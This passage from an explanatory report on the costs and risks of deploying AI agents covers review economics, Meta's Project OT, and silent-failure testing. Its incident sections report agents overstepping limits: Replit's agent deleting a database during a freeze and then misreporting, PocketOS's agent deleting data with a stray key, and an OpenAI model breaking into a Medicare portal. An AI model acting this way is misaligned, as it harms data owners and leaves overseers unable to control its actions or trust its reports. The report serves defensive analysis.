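That assumption is harsh, because reviewers also reject changes for clumsy style, and some faulty changes never do any damage. If the changes they used to reject cost only about $62 each to fix, removing review breaks even. The decision therefore depends on what a rejected change would have cost if approved, which the company probably doesn't know. It could get a rough estimate by asking an experienced engineer to work out what each of 50 rejected changes would have done.

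The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. In practice, an agent may do well on easy tasks and fail repeatedly on hard ones. The company then pays for several failed attempts before a person does the task from scratch. The cost of building and testing the agent has to be added separately, spread over the number of results the company expects.

Leaving out rare disasters causes a bigger error. If one accepted change in 10,000 causes an outage that costs $1 million, such outages add $100 to the average cost of an accepted change. A company that has accepted 3,000 changes without such an outage will have no record of this cost.

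To decide whether the agent is worth having, the company has to calculate the same figure for its engineers, including the cost of their mistakes. If an engineer's change costs $80 in total and the agent's costs $29, the agent saves $51 per change.

### When outsiders do the reviewing

The cost of reviewing an agent's work sometimes falls on someone other than the person who runs it. In open-source projects, anyone may read the code and propose changes, and maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide which to accept. Suppose a stranger's agent produces changes at $2 each, a maintainer spends $10 worth of time reviewing each one, and only 5% are good enough to accept. Each accepted change then costs the stranger $40 and takes $200 worth of the maintainers' time. If an accepted change is worth $50 to the stranger, perhaps because it improves their CV, it makes sense for them to keep sending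 changes. They also have no reason to check the work first, since the maintainers will do it for free.

There is indirect evidence that this burden has grown. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and estimated that those who had adopted every available kind of AI coding tool opened 2.5 times as many pull requests as they otherwise would have. Some of these would have gone to the developers' own projects or colleagues, so the load on volunteers may have grown by less.

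Maintainers can shift some of the burden back to submitters by requiring a test that demonstrates the fault. They can also refuse all changes from strangers, but then they lose the good ones too. Either way, the burden doesn't appear in the accounts of the organisation running the agent, so to learn about it, the organisation has to ask the people who receive its agent's work.

### More output without as much value

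A business case can also go wrong by counting output that is worth little. Demirer and colleagues tested this by following the effect of AI tools through successive stages of software development. They combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of who used which tool, then compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. They chose the earlier year to avoid comparing adopters with people who were also using AI privately.

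The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete a task on their own. The estimated effects below are for developers who had adopted all three.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
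| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions made available for use) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, so a business case based on commits would overstate the gain in releases sixfold.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to stages that still depend on people, such as review and release. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so extra code is a poor substitute for people's time. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3), where *X* is the incoming code, *H* is human effort, and both start at 1. If *X* rises to 2.8 while *H* stays the same, output rises by 24%. However much *X* rises, output rises by less than 26%.

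One study looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. New applications became more common from mid-2025, with sharp growth in two marketplaces and little change in one. Yet total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share of new applications failed to find even a modest audience. The additional applications may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The data cannot separate these explanations.

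Releases are an imperfect measure of value, however. A team that publishes a new version every month will have twelve releases a year whether each contains three improvements or ten, so the 30% may understate the gain. Demirer and colleagues also did not cover software that companies build for internal use, where many agents are used. Developers choose when to adopt a tool and may do so just as they start a busy project. Matching adopters with people who had been equally active for the previous 12 weeks reduces this problem but can't eliminate it.

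Surveys of whole companies are harder to interpret. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), written for the consultancy McKinsey, reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion are scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. According to ITPro, 37% of respondents reported some effect of AI on earnings, the same share as the year before.

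The survey can't show that the additional agents earned nothing. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, it had 1,719 responses, 36% of them from people at the large organisations, so a rise of 13 percentage points within that group is less than five points of the whole sample. Many of the companies that began scaling agents may also have already been reporting an effect on earnings, and a larger benefit at those companies would leave the 37% unchanged. The answers are respondents' own judgements, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it gains if companies believe that AI is profitable and that they need help to profit from it.

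### Meta's Project OT

In January 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and his senior managers drew up a plan, called Project OT for Organization Transformation, to give AI much of the daily work of thousands of employees. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation, describes the plan based on internal documents and conversations with more than 20 people. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%, with one wave of changes in May and another in November. Meta confirmed the two waves and the 60% figure. It said that the figure came from scenarios for some teams, that those scenarios included transfers as well as layoffs, and that it never intended to cut 60% of its whole workforce.

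Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, told employees that agents would primarily do the work and that "our role is to direct, review and help them improve", according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meet Mark Zuckerberg’s Right-Hand Man Who’s Unleashing AI at Meta*. Much of the payroll would then have become a cost of review in the formula. Bosworth also expected that some tasks would soon need no human involvement, which saves money only if mistakes in those tasks are rare or cheap.

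On 20 May Meta laid off about 8,000 people, roughly 10% of its staff, and moved another 7,000 into AI work at about the same time. The Star's *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026) puts the layoffs and transfers together at about 20% of the workforce. But the night before the layoffs, Zuckerberg had called off the planning for November.

Meta's internal figures give some idea of what the agents were producing. Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220% in a year, according to a June post by Bosworth cited in The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, which summarises the Reuters report. Changes that reached users as new or improved features rose 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose 40%, and the time staff spent on them rose 70%. Meta declined to comment on the data.

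A team that loses 60% of its people can maintain its output only if the rest produce 2.5 times as much. Features had grown to only 1.36 times their earlier level, which would allow a cut of about 26%. Code changes had grown to 3.2 times, which would seem to be more than enough for a 60% cut. A company that judged its agents by code changes could easily have cut far too many jobs, although executives can't have based the January plan on figures from June.

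Some of the figures are good for the agents. Incidents grew about as fast as features and much more slowly than code changes, so the average code change may have caused less trouble than a year earlier. But each incident took about a fifth more time to deal with, and Meta spent about a quarter more time on incidents per feature delivered. The comparison with features is also somewhat unfair, because many improvements to internal platforms are invisible to users.

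The agents caused at least some of the disruption. The Next Web reports that a post in April, before the layoffs, already described unchecked agents performing "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". The reorganisation could also have caused some of the trouble. Gergely, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, reports that some teams lost 30–40% of their people and struggled with their workloads, and that Meta moved engineers with critical knowledge to labelling data for AI training. Nobody has published a breakdown of how much each contributed.

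It is also unclear why Zuckerberg cancelled the second wave. The Next Web attributes the decision to the technology's failure to deliver. Paul reports that Reuters could not determine what prompted it, and mentions disappointing productivity, open revolt among employees and doubts among investors. The revolt was itself damaging. Favourable sentiment in Meta's half-yearly staff survey fell from 74% to 55%, and this discontent may lead skilled engineers, on whom the company depends, to resign long after the plan that caused it.

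### Whether early costs are an investment

In July Zuckerberg told staff that agents had developed more slowly than Meta expected, but that he still expected benefits within three to six months. People often defend an unprofitable deployment this way, arguing that the early costs are an investment because staff learn to use the agent while models become better and cheaper.

A company that had judged AI coding tools by autocomplete would have underestimated later tools. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, while all three generations of tools together raised them by 30%. METR (2026) describes how quickly its own evidence became outdated. Its earlier experiment found that experienced open-source developers took 20% longer with the AI tools of early 2025. When it started a new experiment that August, many developers refused to take part because they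 did not want to work without AI. METR thinks their absence probably makes the measured speed-up too small. The refusals are some evidence that the tools help, although people may also like a tool because it makes their work more pleasant.

Cheaper models are a weaker argument, at least where people review the work. In the example above, halving the price of a run would lower the cost per accepted change from about $29 to $28, and a free model would lower it only to $26. If reviewers accepted 60% of the half-price model's changes instead of 70%, the cost would rise to about $30. Halving the share of late failures would help more, saving $6 per change. Price matters much more for long runs that need little review, which may be why some companies saved so much by changing models.

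To tell an investment from a loss, a deployer first has to separate one-time costs from those that recur with every result. Writing instructions, building tests and correcting old records can be investments. Repeated review of the same kind of change is an investment only if the reviewer's comments lead somebody to improve the agent. The deployer then has to check whether the cost per accepted result is falling for tasks of the same difficulty. If staff learn to give the agent only easy tasks, its results will improve, but the tasks left for people will be harder and take longer.

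The comparison is misleading if the deployer makes it before late failures appear. The company's figures could change in two ways over six months.

| | At launch | Better agent | Hastier review, as it first appears | Hastier review, after faults surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run cost | $2 | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| Review cost | $10 | $8 | $3 | $3 |
| Share accepted | 70% | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Share of accepted results that fail | 3% | 2% | 3% (assumed) | 28.5% |
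| Cost per accepted result | $29 | $20 | $17 | $119 |

In the second column, the agent has improved and reviewers have less to correct. In the last two columns, the agent is no better than at launch, but hurried reviewers now accept 25 of the 30 changes in every hundred that they used to reject. Until those changes fail, the company will probably assume the old failure rate, and hasty review will look like the better investment. The company should therefore calculate the failure rate from results old enough for most faults to have appeared. That could take a few weeks for a website, but might take until the year-end audit for accounts.

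Costs may also fall for reasons unrelated to the agent. The company can check for this by leaving a comparable team without agents and seeing whether its costs fall too. The comparison is imperfect because the team that volunteers for agents may be more enthusiastic, and the other team has to wait for any benefit. Choosing the teams at random and swapping them after three months would largely address both problems.

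The deployer also needs to write down what it expects and by when, because a general promise of benefits within six months is much easier to renew than a specific prediction. If it predicts that the cost will fall from $29 to $22 in six months, and the cost is still $28 then, the people who called the early losses an investment have to explain what went wrong.

### Signs that costs are missing

The clearest warning sign is that nobody can state the cost per completed task. Finance has the supplier's invoice, the engineers know the number of runs, and customer service has the complaints, but no one has combined them. A manager who instead gives the price per run or the hours saved has left out rejected attempts and repairs.

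Reports that measure success only by volume, such as tokens, code changes or closed requests, are another warning sign. Claimed savings that have no visible effect are also a warning. If the shop's agent supposedly saves 100 hours a week, the shop should be paying for fewer hours, its queue should be shorter, or its clerks should be getting other work done. If none of these has changed, the time may have gone into checking and correcting the agent's work.

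Invoices that grow faster than the number of completed tasks suggest that the agent is retrying more often or processing longer texts. The work of fixing the agent's mistakes shows up less directly, such as in overtime in the accounts department or a list of common errors that clerks share privately. Complaints from people outside the company deserve particular attention because the company's records don't include the costs those people bear.

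The shop can find the missing costs by picking 50 refunds that the agent completed three months ago and tracing each one from the first request onwards. It would record every run, every minute a clerk spent on the case, every later correction, and every further message from the customer. If the average cost per refund is £1.40 rather than the 10p in the business case, the shop has to recalculate both the saving and the error rate at which it would stop.

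## Agents with more authority than the task needs

An agent has *excess authority* when it can do more than its task requires. When a refund costs £1.40 to process instead of 10p, the shop loses money slowly and has time to notice, but an agent with excess authority can cause a far larger loss in a single action. The refund agent needs only its four tools. If the shop gives it the bookkeeper's login to save time, it can also pay suppliers, change staff bank details and delete the order history.

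Excess authority is a separate problem from skipped review, because review makes a bad action less likely, while the agent's authority determines how much damage the action can do. A clerk may read every large refund carefully, but the agent can still delete the order history if deletions never reach the clerk. An agent that can only sort incoming emails into folders can run without review for a year, and at worst someone will spend an afternoon re-sorting them.

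### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, whose agent builds software from plain-language requests. TechTarget's *3 enterprise AI horror stories for CISOs from 2025* (2025) reports that he had declared a "code and action freeze", during which the agent was not supposed to change anything without authorisation. The agent then erased a database with the records of hundreds of executives and companies. SFist's *Local company's AI agent panics, deletes production data, then hallucinates a cover-up* (2025) reports that Lemkin had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them.

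Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in the development environment had deleted data from the live production database. He wrote that this "should never be possible".

The freeze failed because it was only an instruction, so the live database accepted the agent's command to delete the data. With an enforced limit, such as an account without permission to delete live data, the database would have returned an error however the model interpreted the freeze.

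Even a very reliable agent needs such limits if it works for long enough. An agent that follows a rule 999 times out of 1,000, and has 50 chances a day to break it, will break it about once every 20 days. The shop can tolerate that for a rule about greeting customers by name, but not for one about deleting their records. Many rules can only be given as instructions because software can't check them. For example, no payment system can check whether a customer's story is plausible. But the most destructive actions, such as deleting a database or paying £5,000, are usually easy to define in software.

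The agent's reports were also unreliable. According to TechTarget, Lemkin had caught it faking data and reports before the deletion. Afterwards, it told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). Its explanation that it had "panicked" is also generated text, and is poor evidence of what went wrong. A deployer has to check the database itself to find out what is lost and what can be recovered.

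Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a "planning-only" mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risk to live code. The separation is an enforced limit that would have prevented the deletion even if the agent had still ignored the freeze. The planning mode is an enforced limit only if the harness withholds the tools for making changes. If it merely adds a sentence to the model's instructions, the agent could ignore that sentence as it ignored the freeze.

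### The PocketOS deletion

Nine months later, an agent reportedly deleted another live database, this time with an access key that nobody had meant it to use. The database belonged to PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, the incident happened on 24 April 2026, when Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane, the firm's founder, writes that a single request to its hosting company, Railway, deleted the live database and all the backups stored with it.

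The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* reports that the agent was trying to fix a mismatch in its login details when it deleted the database, using an access key it had found. PocketOS had not realised that the key allowed deletions. The firm eventually got its data back. The Verge warns that some details come from the agent's own explanation, and nearly everything else rests on Crane's account, so the exact sequence of events is less certain than the deletion.

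Crane blames Cursor's agent, Railway and an industry that "markets AI safety faster than it ships it". Railway does seem to have accepted a drastic request without asking for confirmation. But PocketOS had left a powerful key where the agent could find it. A list of the permissions the firm had deliberately given the agent would have looked harmless. A deployer therefore has to consider everything the agent can reach, including passwords in old files.

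### The Medicare statistics portal

An agent can get into systems that its deployer does not own. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public files on a government portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account. During internal training and evaluation, the company had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but when it had difficulty finding them, it got into the non-public part of the service, ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own.

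OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held only aggregated data (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026) and described the impact as relatively minor (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

OpenAI never gave the agent permission to open these files. It did give the agent more authority than the task needed, by connecting it to the live internet with few of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products when the task required only published figures. Services Australia runs the portal and was responsible for its weakness. But an agent that visits thousands of websites will eventually reach a badly protected one, and its deployer has to plan for that.

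The government did not hear of the breach for 83 days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public | 83 |
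| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes the breach public | 97 |

OpenAI found the incident only because it was reviewing old runs after the break-in at Hugging Face in July. It then waited at least 29 days before telling Services Australia. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Yet the email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, which was wrong. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published 18 days later, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An earlier, vaguer warning would have been more useful,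 because Services Australia could have closed the gap and changed its passwords. Kwon now agrees that it is better to notify people with partial information.

He also accepted that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. People may therefore be unable to ask for a pause because they don't know an agent has entered their systems. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents took unintended actions.

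### Remedies, and what each would have changed

Security engineers follow the principle of *least privilege*, which limits each account to the access its task requires. For an agent, this starts with an account of its own. AWS had given Kiro the same permissions as the engineers who operated it. With a separate account, the deployer can set the agent's permissions without restricting a person, cut off its access without locking anyone out, and see in the log whether the agent or a person took an action. Credentials that worked only on the development database would have prevented the Replit deletion. At PocketOS, a separate account would not have been enough, because the agent found another key. The firm would also have needed to keep its keys out of the agent's reach and check what each one allowed. Separate credentials would not have helped in the Medicare case, because the agent did not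 enter through an account that OpenAI had given it.

A deployer can also begin with read-only access and later allow changes, one kind at a time. The PocketOS agent was working on a test copy and had no need to alter live data. Lemkin's agent did have to write code, but a freeze is in effect a period of read-only access, and Replit could have enforced it as one. OpenAI's task only required reading. The company has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and supplies saved copies of web pages instead, so nothing the agent sends can reach the website. This would have prevented the breach. However, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company told the New South Wales government of another hack shortly before the October hearing, this time within 48 hours. If that hack took place after OpenAI had blocked live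 access, the block was incomplete.

An agent with read-only access can still do harm by reading private data and passing it on. TechTarget describes a flaw that the security firm Invariant Labs found in May 2025 in a tool connecting AI assistants to GitHub. An attacker's text in a public project could lead an assistant to collect data from the user's private projects, because one access key covered both. Invariant Labs recommended keys with narrower access.

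When the agent does have to change things, the deployer can often make its actions reversible. The shop could hold each refund for 24 hours before the bank sends it, and its database could hide deleted records for a week before erasing them. If Railway had delayed erasure this way, PocketOS could have restored its data in minutes. The Replit deletion turned out to be reversible, but the agent, the only adviser Lemkin had at hand, told him it wasn't, so staff should practise a recovery before they need one. A delay would not have helped Services Australia, because once an agent's operator has read a file, the disclosure can't be reversed.

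Backups protect against an agent's deletions only if the agent can't delete them too. PocketOS kept its backups in the same place as its data, and one request deleted both. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*, an aggregator's summary, reports that the firm had to use a three-month-old copy until Railway restored the rest from backups at another site. At the kitchenware shop, a three-month-old copy would be missing about 180,000 refund requests, while last night's copy would be missing at most 2,000. The shop should keep the nightly copy with a different company, protected by a password that isn't in any of the agent's files.

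Finally, the deployer needs a stop control that works remotely, such as a button on the duty manager's phone that cancels the agent's credentials. Summer Yue had to run to her computer to stop OpenClaw from deleting her emails. But a stop control would not have saved the PocketOS database, which was gone in nine seconds, and nobody at OpenAI knew in June that there was anything to stop. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and called staff for an urgent review.

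A stop control is most useful when damage builds up over time. The shop's maximum loss before somebody stops the agent is the largest payment the agent can make, multiplied by the payments per minute and the minutes until the stop. If the agent can make five refunds a minute of up to £50 each, and it takes 40 minutes to wake the manager, the shop can lose £10,000. If the agent uses the bookkeeper's login, which has a limit of £5,000, the shop can lose £1 million. Halving the manager's response time would halve the maximum loss, but lowering the limit from £5,000 to £50 reduces it a hundredfold.

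### What narrow permissions cost

Agents are useful partly because they can handle steps nobody foresaw, and any missing permission may force them to stop and wait for a person. But enforced limits often hinder agents less than this suggests, and can even reduce approval prompts. If Lemkin's agent had worked on a separate copy of the database, it could have deleted and rebuilt anything there without asking him. Sometimes, though, an agent does need the dangerous permission to do its job well.

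Suppose the shop's website fails at three in the morning during the Christmas sales, and the shop loses £200 in orders each minute. An agent with full access to the live systems could repair the fault at once. An agent with read-only access can find the cause but has to wake an engineer to fix it. If the engineer takes 30 minutes to start work, the shop loses £6,000 in that time.

Whether full access is worth the risk depends on how often the agent would make things much worse. If it destroys data worth £500,000 in one of every 500 repairs, the expected loss is £1,000 per repair, and full access is the better choice. If it does so in one of every 50, the expected loss is £10,000, and waking the engineer is cheaper. The two options break even at a rate of 1.2%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below this, the shop would need about 250 repairs without such a loss, which would take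 more than 40 years at six failures a year. The shop could stage failures on a copy of the website, but these would usually be failures that somebody already understands.

The shop could instead let the agent restart the server and restore yesterday's version of the site, both of which an engineer can undo in the morning. If these two actions fix four of the six yearly failures, the narrower permissions still cost the shop £12,000 in orders lost to the other two. A larger shop that loses £2,000 a minute during a failure might reasonably choose broader permissions.

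OpenAI's saved web pages probably have a drawback too. One of its agents had also consulted a public crime map in New South Wales, which returns figures in response to queries. Saved pages can't contain the answer to every query, so a model trained on them may learn less about using such tools. On the skin-medicine question, it would still have been much better for the model to report that it couldn't find the figure than to break in to look for it.

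### Signs that authority has outgrown the task

The agent's instructions are a good place to start looking for excess authority. Each prohibition, such as "never change a customer's bank details", suggests that the agent can take that action. For each one, the shop should ask whether the payment system or the database could block the action instead.

The shop can then compare what the agent's account allows with what the agent has done in the past three months. If the account has 40 permissions and the agent has used six, somebody should have to justify each of the other 34. A few will be for rare cases, but others will be left over from a temporary change or a task the agent no longer does. If the manager raised the limit for unapproved refunds to £200 "for now" after Christmas and it is still £200 in March, the agent's limit is four times the one the shop tested.

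Refused requests deserve attention even though they show that the access limit worked. According to Information Age's reconstruction, OpenAI's agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency before it turned to the Medicare portal. An alarm at that stage might have given staff time to end the run. A single refusal often has a harmless cause, such as a mistyped order number. An agent that responds to a refusal by trying another route to the same data is more worrying.

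The log may also show the agent using someone else's credentials, for instance if the bookkeeper's account makes a payment at four in the morning while she is asleep. If nobody can say what a key allows, the shop should assume it allows too much until somebody has checked. An employee can check by logging in to a copy of the system with the agent's credentials and trying to delete an order, pay £5,000 and open the salary records.

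## How warning signs are recognised

Services Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not emailed. Many deployment failures likewise trigger no error message, so a deployer that waits for one will miss them. But it can't treat every odd result as a warning, because an agent that handles 2,000 requests a day will always produce a few. The deployer has to find failures that nobody reported, then work out whether there are more than chance would explain.

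### Failures that raise no alarm

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes 22 silent failures over eight weeks in one agent system, a personal assistant that Wu, an independent researcher, owns and operates. The assistant has run on a single Mac since March 2026. It has about 40 scheduled jobs, uses models from eight providers, and sends Wu replies and daily digests through messaging apps. The study includes only incidents in which something failed in live use while every automated indicator stayed green, and Wu later traced the full cause. The failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days.

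| Class | Incidents | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the environment | 1 | Correct code meets an operating system that behaves differently from the test machine | A monitoring script stops working for seven days |
| Wrong assumptions | 4 | The code relies on something that is untrue in the live system | A component looks for a file in three wrong places and runs without its filter for five days |
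| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | A later step drops the error or strips out its cause | An alert mentions a "bad gateway" but not the used-up quota behind it |
| Fabrication | 4 | A model turns an error into believable text | A digest announces a software release that never happened |
| Skipped steps and blocked diagnosis | 8 | Somebody forgets an operational step, or the diagnostic tools can't see the fault | A new job never runs because nobody added it to the schedule |

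In the 13-hour incident, the agent finished a task and wrote a note about it in HEARTBEAT.md, which it treated as an ordinary file. However, the harness uses that file to make the model answer with a code word whenever nothing needs attention, and then deletes the code word from outgoing messages. The user therefore got no replies for 13 hours, although every component was working as designed.

A backup had been failing silently for 60 days. Wu ruled out six explanations before discovering that the operating system was blocking the scheduled job's access to the disk. It was also blocking Wu's diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal.

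A person looking at the output found about 70% of the failures, often after noticing something as vague as a digest that seemed shallow. The system's 4,286 unit tests, which automatically check small parts of a program, found almost none. This is partly because Wu studied only silent failures, which exclude any fault that a test catches. The results for the system's 827 other automated checks are more informative. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place at the time could not have fully caught any of them. The checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 from recurring. Wu also found that 67 checks had run no code for months but had reported success every time.

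Green indicators may mean only that nobody is checking the part that failed. Wu now breaks the system on purpose to make sure each new check raises an alarm. The kitchenware shop could do the same by putting a wrong refund in the clerks' queue and timing how long someone takes to object.

### Errors that turn into plausible text

Wu calls the fabrication class *fail-plausible*, because the system turns an internal error into fluent, believable and false output. In one case, a nightly job collected findings from about 290 notes to write a digest. A malformed character in one note cut a request short, and the server returned an error message. A logging mistake put that message where the job stored its findings, so the model writing the digest received error messages and an instruction to look for themes in them. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system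 sent to the owner as a routine digest. The crisis was invented, since Wu's study ended before the real break-in at Hugging Face in July.

An ordinary failure leaves a gap that someone may notice, but this digest arrived on time and read well. The most important fix was sending diagnostic messages through a separate channel, which took three characters of code. Better instructions to the model would have helped less, because it was already doing what it was asked with the material it received.

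The shop's agent could fail in the same way. If the order lookup returned an error page, the agent might tell a customer that the courier was having technical problems. The customer would wait, and the manager would see a polite reply and a closed case.

Software can find some failures of this kind. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested inexpensive monitors on naturally occurring failures. A check that each run was complete caught all seven runs that had silently stopped early, while monitors trained on healthy runs caught only one of three fabrications. Ten cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the difference makes sense because it is easier to write a check for a missing step than for a false sentence. Dubey suggests using the tool results the agent received to recompute any total it states. The shop could similarly check every amount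 the agent mentions to a customer against the shop's payment records.

Wu also uses a model to criticise the previous day's output. It has found real faults, including a fabrication, but it had two bugs of its own and once wrongly reported that a text had been cut short. For now, a person still has to read the output that customers see. Wu sets aside 30 minutes a week for this, with no coding allowed.

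These figures come from one system with an unusually attentive owner, and Wu does not claim that the frequencies apply elsewhere. Wu built the system, classified its failures and wrote the paper with Claude, Anthropic's model, and nobody independent checked the classification. The study also leaves out any failure that was still undetected when it ended, so the longest delays may be missing. At the shop, where 1,700 decisions a day go out unread, people would probably find a smaller share of the failures and take longer to find them. The mechanisms are more likely to apply elsewhere, because most systems have logs, schedules and error messages that can go wrong in the same ways.

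### What a clean record can show

Even if the shop looks carefully and finds no errors in its 500 test cases, the true error rate could still be 0.6%. This follows from the *rule of three*, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* independent tasks without a failure. The rule works because the chance of a clean record, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So 300 clean tasks still allow a failure rate of 1%.

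Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. This matters just as much for agents, because missed errors raise the bound. If the shop's checks catch only half of wrong refunds, 300 clean tasks allow a true rate of up to 2%. If they catch a third, as Dubey's monitors did with fabrications, the bound rises to 3%.

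Rare, severe failures are much harder to rule out. Under the same rule, the shop would need 30,000 clean requests to show that an agent discloses a stranger's address less than once in 10,000 requests. Checking them at two minutes each would take a clerk 1,000 hours, so the shop has to rely mainly on limiting the agent's access to prevent harms like this.

The rule also assumes that the tester chose the number of tasks in advance. Suppose the tester runs a batch of 300, finds an error, makes a change that has no effect, and runs a new batch. An agent with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of completing any one batch without an error, but roughly an even chance of producing at least one clean batch in 14. If the tester reports only the clean batch, it is weak evidence that the error rate is low.

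### A test that can stop early

A tester who wants to check the results after every task needs a test designed for that. Suppose the shop would gladly launch an agent with a 0.5% error rate, but not one at its limit of 2%. It accepts a 5% risk of rejecting the good agent and a 10% risk of accepting the bad one. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives these as the standard values for judging batches of goods from samples.

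*AgentAssay* (2026) applies a test to agents that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the *sequential probability ratio test*. The tester keeps a running score, which is the logarithm of how much more probable the results so far would be at a 2% error rate than at 0.5%. A wrong refund is four times as probable at 2%, so it adds ln 4, or 1.386. A correct refund is slightly less probable at 2%, so it adds ln(0.98/0.995), or −0.0152. After *n* tasks with *k* failures, the score is

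1.386*k* − 0.0152(*n* − *k*)

The two risks determine where the test ends. The shop rejects the agent when the score reaches ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.890, and accepts it when the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.251. Between these limits it continues testing.

Three failures add 4.159 to the score. The total stays above 2.890 if the agent completes no more than 83 other tasks correctly, so three failures within the first 86 tasks trigger a stop. An agent with no failures reaches the lower limit after 149 tasks.

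| Failures so far | Stop if they all occur within | Accept after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 149 tasks |
| 1 | – | 241 tasks |
| 2 | – | 333 tasks |
| 3 | 86 tasks | 425 tasks |
| 4 | 178 tasks | 518 tasks |

Two failures never trigger a stop, even if they are the first two tasks. That seems wrong, and it happens because the rule compares only two error rates. Two failures in a row are 16 times as probable at 2% as at 0.5%, which is below the shop's limit of 18. A sensible tester would stop anyway to investigate, because an agent that fails its first two tasks may well have an error rate of 50%.

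By Wald's approximations, the test takes an average of about 244 tasks if the true error rate is 0.5% and 185 if it is 2%. The true averages are somewhat higher because the last failure usually carries the score past the limit. A fixed-size test with the same risks would need more than 400 tasks. *AgentAssay* claims an even larger saving in its own example, with an average of 34 trials needed to detect a fall in an agent's pass rate from 90% to 80%, but its formula gives an average of about 54.

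By the rule of three, 149 clean tasks give the shop good evidence that the agent's error rate is below about 2%, but not that it is as low as 0.5%. An agent with a true rate of 1% would pass this test about two times in three.

A low error rate also doesn't show what kinds of failure are still to come. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that the next task will produce a kind of failure the tester hasn't seen. A classic estimate of this probability is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of tasks. If three kinds of failure each occurred exactly once in 500 tests, the estimate is 0.6%. The paper instead calculates an upper bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it, so the tester can stop as soon as the bound is low enough. The bound doesn't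 account for severity, so a new failure that deletes the order history counts the same as one that misspells a name.

### Tasks that are alike, and conditions that change

The rule of three and Wald's test both assume that each task's result is independent of the others. Suppose the shop's 300 test requests are 30 variations on each of ten stories, and the agent gets all the variations on a story right or all of them wrong. The shop then has ten independent results instead of 300. Even if all ten are successes, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

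Several failures with the same cause can also set off a false alarm. If somebody uploads a faulty price list, the agent may pay three wrong refunds within an hour and fail the test because of a single fault that wasn't its own. The shop should still stop paying refunds until it has fixed the list, but it has learned little about the agent's usual error rate. It would do better to group failures by cause and spread its test cases over different products, customers and days.

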